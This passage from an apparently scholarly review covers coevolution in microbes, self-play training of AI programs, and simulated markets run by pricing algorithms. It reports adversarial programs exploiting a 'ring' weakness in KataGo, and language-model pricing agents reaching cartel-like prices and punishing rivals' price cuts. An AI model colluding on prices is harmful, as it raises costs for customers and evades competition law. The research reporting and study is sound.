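where C measures how far the parasites lag behind the hosts and a is a positive constant. Suppose the lag is an eighth of a cycle, or C = π/4. Contemporary parasites then do best only if the samples are between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle apart. If the gap is smaller, future parasites do best, as in an arms race. If it is a whole cycle, past, present and future parasites do equally well, as if nothing had evolved. An earlier study of the same two species at another site found no sign of coevolution, which could mean either that there was none or that the samples were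 the wrong distance apart.

The parasite's infectivity fluctuated with no lasting trend, but its harm to the water fleas rose steadily. Newer samples produced more spores and reduced the fleas' fertility more. Betts, Gray and colleagues found in *High parasite diversity accelerates host adaptation and diversification* that bacteria facing a greater variety of phages shifted from fluctuating selection towards an arms race, with mutations that gave resistance to many phages at once.

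### New types in a constant flask

An environment can also change when experimenters try hard to keep it constant. In 1988, Richard Lenski set up twelve populations of *E. coli*, which have since passed 75,000 generations. *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* describes their environment as simple and well controlled. Every day, experimenters move 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings.

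*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (2023) describes a population in which a type that forms large colonies and a type that forms small ones have coexisted for more than 14,000 generations, or about six years. Both kept evolving and no third type displaced them, whereas on a fixed landscape with one food, the fastest-growing type should eventually replace the others. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection in Temporal Genetic Data* (2024) summarizes a 2017 analysis by Benjamin Good and colleagues, who found that separate lineages had coexisted for over 10,000 generations in several populations while new mutations kept taking over within each lineage.

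Clonal interference, in which several lineages carry useful mutations and none has yet displaced the others, is a possible alternative but may not be the whole explanation. *Parallel Evolutionary Dynamics of Adaptive Diversification in Escherichia coli* (2013) describes experiments in which a mutation called *wecF*-244 spread quickly through one *E. coli* lineage and then levelled off, although no new mutation had appeared to stop it. The experimenters had not changed the conditions, so the bacteria must have changed how useful the mutation was, probably by altering the food available to each other.

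Frequency-dependent effects may be common. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) tested beneficial mutations from early in Lenski's experiment and found that their advantage usually depended on how common they were. Some of these mutations could therefore stop spreading partway, as Hawks do among Doves. *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria* reports a similar result for *E. coli* in the guts of four mice, where none of the tens of beneficial mutations found took over completely in about 3,600 generations. Frequency dependence is only one of the likely causes there, because a gut also has different places to live.

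Stable coexistence is still not a general rule. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* (2021) followed yeast in a constant environment and questioned whether the finding of stable coexistence extends beyond *E. coli*. Frequency dependence can affect how fast a type spreads without stopping it, so frequency-dependent mutations could be nearly universal even if lasting coexistence is not.

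### Cooperators and cheaters in yeast

Baker's yeast can live on sucrose by releasing an enzyme that splits it into simpler sugars. A cell captures only about 1 per cent of the sugar it releases, and the rest diffuses to other cells (Allen and Nowak, 2013, *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*). Jeff Gore and colleagues made cheater strains that lack the enzyme and so avoid the burden of making it. In most of their experiments, cooperators and cheaters settled into a stable mixture. When cooperators are rare, little free sugar is available and the 1 per cent they keep gives them an advantage, but when they are common, cheaters do better. These incentives match the Hawk–Dove game, which is a milder social dilemma than the prisoner's dilemma.

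Sanchez and Gore (2013) also let population size vary in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*. Large populations with enough cooperators settled into a mixture of cooperators and non-cooperators. Small ones collapsed even as their share of cooperators rose, because too few cells were left to produce the sugar they all needed. Selection was favouring the trait that could have saved these populations, unlike in evolutionary suicide, but it acted too slowly.

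The stable mixtures were also fragile. Technology Networks' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment* reports that when the experimenters suddenly began to dilute the populations much more heavily, all the populations of pure cooperators survived but only one of six mixed populations did. The sample of mixed populations was small, but the difference in survival was large. Before the change, the mixed populations had been about as dense as the pure ones, so their density did not show that they were more vulnerable.

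Cheaters can sometimes help the group. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that yeast populations could grow best when they contained both cheaters and cooperators. Yeast uses sugar wastefully when it is plentiful, so a population of pure cooperators can release more sugar than it uses efficiently. In engineered bacteria, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, found that a population collapse caused by cheaters can help cooperation recover. When only a few cells remain, in separate groups, some groups may contain only cooperators, and these grow back fastest.

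*Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* (2026) shows that density can change the payoffs between two types of yeast. One type forms clusters that sink quickly, and single cells of the other type can attach to the clusters and sink with them. The single cells do well when the yeast is dense, but at low density they seldom meet a cluster. Their payoff therefore depends on the total number of cells as well as the share of each type, so a payoff table measured at one density can be wrong at another.

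### Comparison with learning machines

The experimental methods apply to learning machines better than the results do. A developer can save a program at every stage of training, as microbiologists freeze bacteria, and later test it against past, present and future opponents. The developer can also train one copy against a fixed opponent and another against an opponent that keeps learning. Phages that had evolved with a fixed host failed against evolved bacteria, which is a reason to test programs this way, since high scores against a fixed opponent may not last once the opponent adapts.

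The rates and outcomes are less likely to carry over. Bacteria can't foresee how their rivals will respond, and a mutation doesn't become more likely because it would be useful. A program that predicts its opponents' responses might avoid a cycle that bacteria would enter, or exploit an opponent before it adapts. Programs also depend less on inheritance. A yeast cell without the enzyme gene has offspring without it, but a program can change its behaviour during its lifetime or learn from the output of an unrelated program. In that respect it is closer to the yellow-throated lizards, whose strategy seems to depend partly on how they develop.

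Microbiologists can also study millions of cells per flask over many generations, and can start several populations from the same state. Widely used AI systems are far fewer, their developers can redesign them at any time, and their history happens only once. Since the coevolving phages diverged even from identical starts, a single history of interacting AI systems would be weak evidence of what would happen if developers started again.

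## Experiments with programs trained against each other

In self-play, developers train a program against copies, past versions or relatives of itself so that its environment changes as it learns. A program that reliably beats a fixed opponent has little more to learn from it, but a copy improves whenever the program does. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program trained this way, was competing with human experts by the early 1990s. DeepMind's AlphaZero later became superhuman at chess and Go, starting from little more than the rules.

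### Autocurricula

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) imagine someone playing Go alone, with only black stones, trying to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones produces a game that people have studied for thousands of years, because each player's new ideas create new problems for the other to solve. Leibo and colleagues call this self-generated sequence of problems an autocurriculum. Learners in an autocurriculum try new behaviour without any special reward for experimenting, because their old behaviour has stopped working.

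In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI produced the best-known example, a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders scored points when no seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored points otherwise. Neither team scored points for using the boxes and ramps. The hiders first learned to run away, and then to barricade themselves behind boxes during their head start. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the barricades, so the hiders began to lock the ramps in place far from the shelter. After nearly 400 million games, the seekers discovered that they could climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, which the simulated physics happened to allow. The hiders then learned to lock every box before hiding.

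An autocurriculum doesn't have to keep producing harder problems. In rock–paper–scissors, players set each other the same three problems forever. Leibo and colleagues expect a game with few strategies to approach a Nash equilibrium, where new problems stop appearing, but they think Go and chess are large enough for self-play to keep producing new ideas. Even in Go, progress includes some forgetting. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, rediscovered several standard sequences of human play during training and later dropped some of them for other moves.

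### Cycling, forgetting and stagnation

As with parasites and their hosts, it is hard to tell from steady scores in self-play whether programs are improving. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who evolved simulated pursuers and evaders in the 1990s, proposed a kind of time-shift experiment in which current programs play against their opponents' ancestors. A program that has improved should beat the old opponents as well as the new ones.

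A program that trains only against its latest opponent gets no practice against earlier ones and may forget how to beat them. Leibo and colleagues point out that an abandoned strategy can then return and restart the same sequence of strategies. This cycle can happen even in a game where a single program could, in principle, learn to beat all the earlier strategies.

Programs can also stop improving while they are still weak. Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack called such outcomes "mediocre stable states" in 1998. For example, two chess programs that agreed to a draw after a few moves of every game would never lose, but they would learn little chess. A mediocre stable state need not be a Nash equilibrium, because there may be a much better strategy that neither program can find by small changes. Stable scores are therefore not a reliable sign of skill, just as a settled population is not a reliable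 sign of high payoffs.

### Training against a population

The usual remedy for cycling is to keep old opponents and train against a mixture of them. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general method called policy-space response oracles:

1. Start with one strategy for each player, such as random play.
2. Play every strategy against every opposing strategy, and enter the average payoffs in a table.
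3. Use the table to compute a mixture of strategies for each player, for example a Nash equilibrium.
4. Hold the mixtures fixed, and train a new strategy for each player against the other player's mixture.
5. Add the new strategies to the table and go back to step 2.

The opponents do not learn during step 4, so the environment changes only between rounds. Each new program therefore trains in a fixed environment, and ordinary training methods work.

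Suppose both players start with rock in rock–paper–scissors. The first round of training produces paper, which beats rock. The equilibrium of the two-strategy table is then all paper, so the next round produces scissors. The table now contains all three strategies, its equilibrium is an equal mix of them, and no new strategy can beat that mix. A learner trained only against the latest opponent would return to rock after scissors and keep cycling.

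With exact training and an equilibrium mixture, the method always reaches an equilibrium of any two-player game with finitely many strategies. In the worst case, as here, it has to list every strategy first, which is impossible in a game like Go. Lanctot and colleagues also warn that a program trained against an equilibrium mixture may do badly in situations that the mixture never reaches, so their version gives every old strategy at least a small weight.

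Experimenters measured this kind of narrowness in a two-player game of laser tag. They trained pairs of programs together in separate runs that differed only in their random starting points, then matched programs from different runs. With unfamiliar partners, the combined score fell by 34 per cent on one map and 72 per cent on a larger one. A variant of the population method reduced these losses to about 6 and 15 per cent. In a game of collecting apples, where the programs had little need to respond to each other, changing partners made almost no difference. Like the phages that evolved alongside bacteria, the laser-tag programs had adapted to their particular partners, so a high score in one run was a poor guide to general ability. Pricing algorithms that learn together can have the same weakness.

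### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind used a larger population in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*. Its league contained three main agents, one for each of the game's races, and a growing archive of frozen copies of past players. A main agent played about 35 per cent of its training games against current main agents and 50 per cent against the archive. The remaining 15 per cent were against opponents it could no longer beat and others that had exposed its weaknesses.

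The league chose difficult opponents from the archive more often. For example, if an opponent's weight is the square of its chance of winning, an opponent that wins half its games gets 25 times the weight of one that wins a tenth.

The league also trained exploiters, programs that only had to find weaknesses in other players and didn't have to be good at *StarCraft* in general. Some played only the current main agents, and others played the whole archive. When an exploiter found a weakness, the league stored a frozen copy of the exploiter, so the main agents had to fix the weakness and keep it fixed. Many exploiters then started again from a program that imitated human players. After 44 days, the league had created about 900 players, and its main agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players.

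### Where games have the most cycles

The size of population that a learner needs depends on how many strategies counter each other at its level of skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that cycles are most common at middling skill. The worst players lose to nearly everyone and the best beat nearly everyone, but many styles in between each beat some of the others. If height represents skill and width represents the number of such styles, the game has the shape of a spinning top. Here the split between potential and cyclic parts applies to whole strategies, and the cyclic part varies with skill.

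"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, the players use their opening moves to signal their identities. They then look up which of them should win in a shared list, and the other plays to lose. Since the list can assign wins in any pattern, it can assign them in an enormous cycle. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof doesn't show that learners will get caught in such cycles.

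Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine games that people play, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and *StarCraft II*. For most of them, they built about 1,000 players from search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. They computed an equilibrium mixture of all the players, set aside the players it used as the first group, and repeated the process on the rest. A large group means that there are many styles at that level and no single one dominates the others. Across the nine games, the groups were largest at middling skill. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, from an online platform.

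Czarnecki and colleagues then simulated learning with populations of different sizes. They began with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average, which made the test hard. Small populations cycled. Larger ones reached higher skill before they began to cycle, and above a critical size nearly all of them reached the best strategy. The critical size varied between games. In a game of pure skill, a single learner was enough, but populations of every size kept cycling in the Disc game, an artificial game that is cyclic throughout.

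These simulations could select only among players the experimenters had already built. A learner in the full game can find strategies outside that sample, and some of those may beat the player that seemed strongest.

### Adversaries against Go programs

In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a leading Go program that had learned mainly by self-play and was far stronger than any human. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could beat the adversary. Since KataGo beats any amateur, the three form a rock–paper–scissors cycle.

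The adversary's main trick is to let KataGo surround a group of stones with a large ring, and then surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. Other self-play Go programs had the same weakness. KataGo had little practice against the trick because copies of KataGo seldom play that way in self-play.

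In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and found that newly trained adversaries could still beat all of them. For the first, KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training. For the second, Tseng's team repeatedly trained KataGo against new adversaries, and for the third they built a Go program with a different type of neural network. The first two defences protected KataGo against the old attacks, but the new adversaries won 91 per cent of their games against the first program, 81 per cent against the second and 78 per cent against the third. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

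In the spinning-top picture, KataGo must still be some way below the top, since perfect play has no such weakness. A ranking based on games against ordinary opponents did not reveal this. The results also show that moving last is an advantage, because an attacker who trains against a released program has a fixed target, while the developers must prepare for attacks that nobody has found yet.

### Digital Red Queen

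Core War, a programming game from 1984, lets researchers study such contests among small programs. Players write programs called warriors, and a simulator puts them into a shared memory, typically a ring of 8,000 cells, and runs one instruction from each in turn. Warriors can overwrite each other's code and their own, and the aim is to be the last one running. A common tactic is to scatter instructions that halt any program that runs them.

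In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved warriors using a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify the code. Over a battle between N warriors, the simulator awards N points at a steady rate, split equally among those still running. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5. The search groups warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best in each group, so unusual warriors can survive long enough to be improved. Without this grouping, the search did much worse, especially in later rounds.

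The first experiment used fixed opponents. For each of 294 human-written warriors, the search ran for 1,000 steps to produce a warrior that could beat it. Together, the evolved warriors matched or beat 283 of the 294, or 96.3 per cent. But this total counts a human warrior as matched or beaten if any one of the evolved warriors succeeds, including the one that evolved against it. On average, a single evolved warrior matched or beat only 27.9 per cent. The search was very good at solving a fixed problem, but most of the solutions failed against other opponents. (Warriors that the language model wrote without any evolution beat 1.7 per cent on average.)

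In the second experiment, each run began with one human-written warrior. The first round evolved a champion against it, and each later round evolved a new champion against that warrior and all the earlier champions together. Kumar and colleagues made 96 runs, each from a different starting warrior, and tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors. Champions from later rounds beat or tied with more of them. One evolved warrior, picked as an example for its strength, beat 80 per cent and tied with another 4 per cent.

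Champions from different runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each champion's behaviour by its scores against the 317 human warriors, and found that the differences between runs shrank from round to round. The code stayed as varied as before, so the programs were reaching similar results in different ways. Biologists call this convergent evolution when it happens in nature, as with the separately evolved eyes of insects and mammals. But the trend was weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs, and on the fitted curve full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some of it may also follow from the champions' growing generality, because warriors that beat almost everyone must have similar records.

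In *Digital Red Queen*, old champions never change and each round adds only one opponent, so the latest champion makes up 50% of the opposition in the second round but only 10% in the tenth. Kumar and colleagues point out that the fitness function therefore changes less each round, and that this partly explains why successive champions in the same run became more alike. It doesn't explain why separate runs converged, since each had its own starting warrior and its own past champions. The phages in the last section, by contrast, diverged when their hosts could evolve.

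The archive also reduced cycling. When each round used the last ten champions instead of only the latest, the number of trios that beat each other in a circle fell by 77 per cent. But generality also rose in runs that used only the latest champion, so the longer archive isn't the only source of the improvement. The experiment didn't include populations in which many warriors adapt at once. Kumar and colleagues suggest this as a next step, and it would be closer to Van Valen's Red Queen.

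### Language models that play games

Self-play can also train language models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The average score of a four-billion-parameter model on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, although it trained only on games. When the same model instead learned to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, it reached only 39.7 per cent.

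Training against a fixed opponent helped at first and then levelled off. The learner lost every game to one of Google's Gemini models at the start and won 62.5 per cent late in training. The self-play learner won between 50.9 and 52.3 per cent of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that self-play kept the opponent challenging, but a learner that had stopped improving, or was cycling through the same strategies, would also win about half its games. The reasoning tests are better evidence because they stay the same while the opponent changes.

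Whoever moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win means less for the first player than for the second. Liu and colleagues kept a separate running average of results for each role in each game and trained the model on how far each result was above or below that average. Without these averages, the model's written reasoning before its moves shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44 to 40 per cent.

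### Task setters and solvers

In another form of self-play, one program writes problems and another solves them. Unlike a game, whose rules determine the winner, a newly invented problem has no answer key. *Absolute Zero* (2025) therefore uses coding tasks, whose answers a computer can check by running the code.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without an outside check. They started a setter and a solver from the same model and trained them in turn on mathematics problems. The solver answers each problem ten times. If a share p of its answers agree with the most common one, the setter earns

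1 − 2|p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The setter gets the full point when half the answers agree, but only 0.2 when nine out of ten do, so it learns to write problems at the edge of the solver's ability. The solver then trains on problems where between three and seven answers agreed, and treats the most common answer as correct.

This worked for a few rounds before scores fell. The average mathematics score of a four-billion-parameter model rose by about 6.5 points from 42.6 per cent, peaking after three rounds. In one set of runs, it dropped from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth round, which was still above its starting score. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. Larger models took longer to decline, but every size that Huang and colleagues tested over many rounds eventually did.

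One reason is that answer keys became less accurate as the problems got harder. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, the share of correct answers in the training data fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds. But wrong answers can't fully explain the decline. In a separate check with another judge, the smallest model began to decline when 70.6 per cent of its answers were correct, while the four-billion-parameter model was still at its peak with only 48.8 per cent correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases. When a single model played both roles, it peaked after one round and its answer keys were less accurate throughout.

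Other work identifies failures in the setter, which writes the problems. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), setters drift towards problems that are trivial or impossible. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the variety of problems stagnates early, around the time solvers stop improving, and that measures based on wording do not detect this stagnation. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a form of cycling in which a setter penalised for repetition within one batch can still return to old types of problem in later batches, or test the same skill again in different words.

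The setter's incentives can also lead to a mediocre stable state. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a setter can earn the maximum reward by varying the difficulty of one narrow kind of task. Once the solver can't improve further at that task, learning stops, and the setter has no incentive to change. The paper recommends ending the setter's training before it discovers this strategy.

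Keeping the setter fixed does not solve the problem. In *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching for information, a solver with a fixed setter levelled off and began to overfit, while a solver whose setter also learned did better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, reports a study which concluded that self-play keeps working only if the training data is filtered and the reward is tied to reality, and that it normally collapses if either condition fails. This fits the difference between *R-Zero* and systems that can run code to check an answer, though the decline occurred at very different levels of accuracy, which suggests that accurate answers alone may not be enough.

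*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) combines a task setter with the population method. One language model writes both the environments, such as mazes and driving scenes, and the programs that must deal with them. Predefined helper functions rule out unsolvable environments, and the simulator measures success directly. After each round, the system computes the mixture of all programs so far that has the best worst-case success rate, and the setter designs an environment to defeat that mixture.

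Suppose an old program always solves the first maze but solves the second only 20 per cent of the time, while a new one solves the first 40 per cent of the time and always solves the second. Using the old program three times in seven and the new one otherwise gives a success rate of about 66 per cent on each maze, compared with a worst result of 40 per cent for the new program alone. Protecting against the worst case can lower average performance, which here falls slightly, from 70 to about 66 per cent.

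In the main runs, the latest program did worse on earlier environments, while the mixture kept its performance. The mixture also had the higher average whenever it used more than one program. The published curves show one representative run, and an appendix shows a second. On standard mazes simpler than the evolved ones, the latest program and the mixture both succeeded every time. In an unfamiliar driving town, the mixture averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the latest program averaged 0.62, a small difference given only two runs.

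## Simulated markets run by pricing algorithms

Chess and Go are zero-sum, but firms that sell similar goods can all earn more if they all keep prices high, at their customers' expense. Economists have simulated markets in which learning programs set the prices, and this has become the most closely studied case of learners that form each other's environment. They call a price supracompetitive if it is above the price in the one-shot competitive equilibrium. Competition law mostly targets agreements between people, so it may not cover programs that arrive at such prices by trial and error.

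High prices could last for two reasons. The firms may be locked in at an equilibrium, because rivals would respond to any undercutting by cutting their prices too. Or a program may have stopped learning, so that it no longer tries alternatives even though it could earn more by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs. Further experimentation could restart learning in the second case, but a lock-in should survive it.

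### Two learners in one market

A Q-learner keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each possible action in each situation. After each action, it updates the corresponding entry using the profit it received and the highest estimate for the situation it has reached. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learners set prices in a market where each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm's sales are

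e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The final 1 represents customers who buy from neither firm. In the one-shot equilibrium both firms charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93. The formula gives the following profits for these two prices:

| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from charging 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
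| Profit from charging 1.93 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

With only these two prices, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm whose rival charges 1.93 could earn even more, 0.41, by charging about 1.66.

Each learner chooses among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and sees only the two prices charged in the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. After each period it updates one entry:

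new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation)

The learners do not know the demand formula and cannot communicate. They experiment often at first and less over time. A single Q-learner in a fixed environment will eventually find the best strategy if it keeps trying every action in every situation. Two learners have no such guarantee, because each one's experiments and improvements change the other's payoffs.

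Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain, which is 0 per cent at the competitive profit and 100 per cent at the monopoly profit:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The learners typically reached about 85 per cent, with prices a little below the monopoly level. Collusion weakened with three or four firms but remained substantial. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its price as well, and both firms then returned to their earlier prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the learners had discovered a scheme of reward and punishment, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

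### Punishment or a halt in learning

High prices can arise without punishment. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation in which Q-learners that could not remember past actions, and so could not punish rivals for them, restricted output even more than Q-learners with a memory.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, then switched learning off and examined the finished strategies. On a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67. Random choice among the permitted prices would average 0.5, so a middling score is weak evidence of collusion. The forced price cut worked as in the original study. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, prices usually recovered within about five periods, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

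Other tests gave less support to the idea that the programs punish undercutting. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival usually cut its price, just as it did when the firm undercut it. They also matched each program with a scripted rival that cooperated until the program undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut this rival.

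A simpler explanation for the return to high prices is that, with learning off, the last two prices fully determine the next two, so prices must eventually settle or repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of algorithms, all 225 situations led to the same price pair or cycle, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Even pairs of randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices 70 per cent of the time.

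A response deters undercutting only if it makes undercutting unprofitable, however the response arose. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore held each program's partner fixed and computed the best possible strategy against it, taking the partner's reactions into account. This strategy earned 17.5 per cent more on average than the learned one. In all but one pair, at least one program could have earned more by switching. A single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy usually loses money, but a well-chosen longer plan usually pays. In nearly all of these pairs, then, learning had stopped before both programs had found their best strategies. In five pairs trained until their strategies had stabilised, as in the original study, the programs could still have gained 10.4 per cent on average.

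Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions reached an equilibrium. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso understand their test for equilibrium, a firm could change only one price before returning to its learned strategy, so the test could miss longer deviations that would have been profitable.

The way the programs experiment helps explain why they miss plans that would exploit high prices. A firm can't learn to cooperate with a rival that prices at random, because such a rival neither rewards nor punishes what the firm does. High prices can therefore take hold only as the experimentation dies away, and by then the programs have seldom tried those plans. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) gives conditions under which prices above the competitive level become an absorbing state once experimentation ends, meaning that the process never leaves that state,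 even if it is not an equilibrium.

The high prices also depended on the two programs having trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, the average price score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The laser-tag programs in the last section also did worse with unfamiliar partners. Calvano and colleagues had also swapped partners, but they let the programs keep learning. Profit gains fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. A new competitor could therefore disrupt high prices without ending them permanently.

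In a separate test, Tran and Yu (2026) still classify Q-learners as punishers. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* reports that when they forced one firm to cheat, a Q-learner cut its price by 1.3 times as much as that firm had, and that cheating for one period lost money. These results agree with the measurements of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, and the disagreement is mainly about the standard for judging the response. The response can discourage a learner that tries one random price at a time, but an equilibrium must withstand any plan that a firm could adopt on its own.

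### Speed and realism

Q-learning takes about a million periods to settle in this market, which is more than a century at one price change an hour. In *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argue that the collusive equilibria take so long to learn that they don't matter to a firm. The simulations also require competitors to adopt the same algorithm at the same moment, with the same settings and the same list of prices, and to keep using it even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel think such close matching would suggest an explicit cartel agreement. They are more worried about firms that use software to carry out an agreement, or that program it to collude.

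Faster algorithms weaken the objection that collusion takes too long to learn. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic learners, whose neural networks apply what they learn about one price to nearby prices. These learners can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly price changes. For comparison, margins at German petrol stations took a couple of years to rise after stations adopted pricing software. But the profit gain in Frick's simulations averaged only about 30 per cent (ranging from 10 to 60 per cent).

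In 36 per cent of Frick's tests, a one-period price cut was unprofitable, and Frick describes the high prices in those cases as mutual best responses. The test does not establish this, because it does not cover plans longer than one period. The share was also 41 per cent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, so many cuts were unprofitable for reasons other than learned punishment. Some of these pairs of algorithms may be locked in, but confirming this would require the best-response calculation that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made for Q-learners. When cuts were profitable, the gain was usually a few hundredths of a per cent, so firms had little reason to change.

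Frick also reports that another method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80 per cent in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if prices change hourly. It charged high prices whatever the rival charged. A rival could undercut it without provoking a response, so the high prices clearly came from a halt in learning.

### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices from a written instruction, without first training in the market. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2026), which put two copies of GPT-4 in the same market for 300 periods. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes the set-up. Each copy received the prices and its own results from the last 100 periods, and wrote plans for its next turn. The instruction had two versions, both of which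 set the goal of maximizing long-run profit. One warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that a lower price usually sells more units.

Prices were above the competitive level under both instructions. They were much higher under the first than the second, and profits under the first were often close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues went back to an earlier point in the simulation and replaced a model's plans with text about avoiding price wars, the model charged more. A model's price also tended to follow its rival's previous price, which Fish and colleagues took as a sign of reward and punishment.

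Following a rival's price cut is weak evidence of punishment, because in this market a firm that maximizes only its current profit will also follow the cut, by 29 to 44 per cent of its size. Tran and Yu found a similar correlation in a model they had told to consider only the current period, which gave it no reason to punish.

Tran and Yu copy a running market, force one firm in the copy to cut its price, and compare what its rival does in the two versions. Of the nine prompted pricing agents they tested, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Other models wrote about price wars but did not start them. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, which changes only the units of each equilibrium, most of these models' prices did not scale in proportion. Those prices came from fixed habits,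 such as favouring certain numbers, so they were not a case of lock-in. They were also not the result of learning that had stopped, because the models had not trained in the market.

Tran and Yu then trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning in the same market. Before training, it charged far more than a monopolist would and earned less than the competitive profit. What it learned depended on its training partner.

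A pricing model trained against a copy of itself learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one and ignored its rival. When trained against a scripted Tit-for-Tat player, which copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high. When two models with this second kind of training met, both charged twice their cost, slightly above the monopoly price. They had learned to avoid price cuts that a rival would punish, but not to punish a rival's cuts. Either firm could therefore have raised its profit by cutting its price by 10 per cent, and prices stayed high only because the models had stopped learning.

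The third partner was a cheater that undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 per cent about half the time, unless a costly price war deterred it. Against this partner, the model learned to match cuts. Two models trained this way also charged twice their cost, but now a 10 per cent cut lost money, because the rival matched it and prices stayed low. That held in four of nine training runs. In those four runs, cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable, because both firms were charging more than the monopoly price and gained from lowering their prices slightly. The pair was therefore not at an equilibrium, although matching protected it against larger cuts. The matching models could not be distinguished from the ones trained against Tit-for-Tat by their prices and profits alone.

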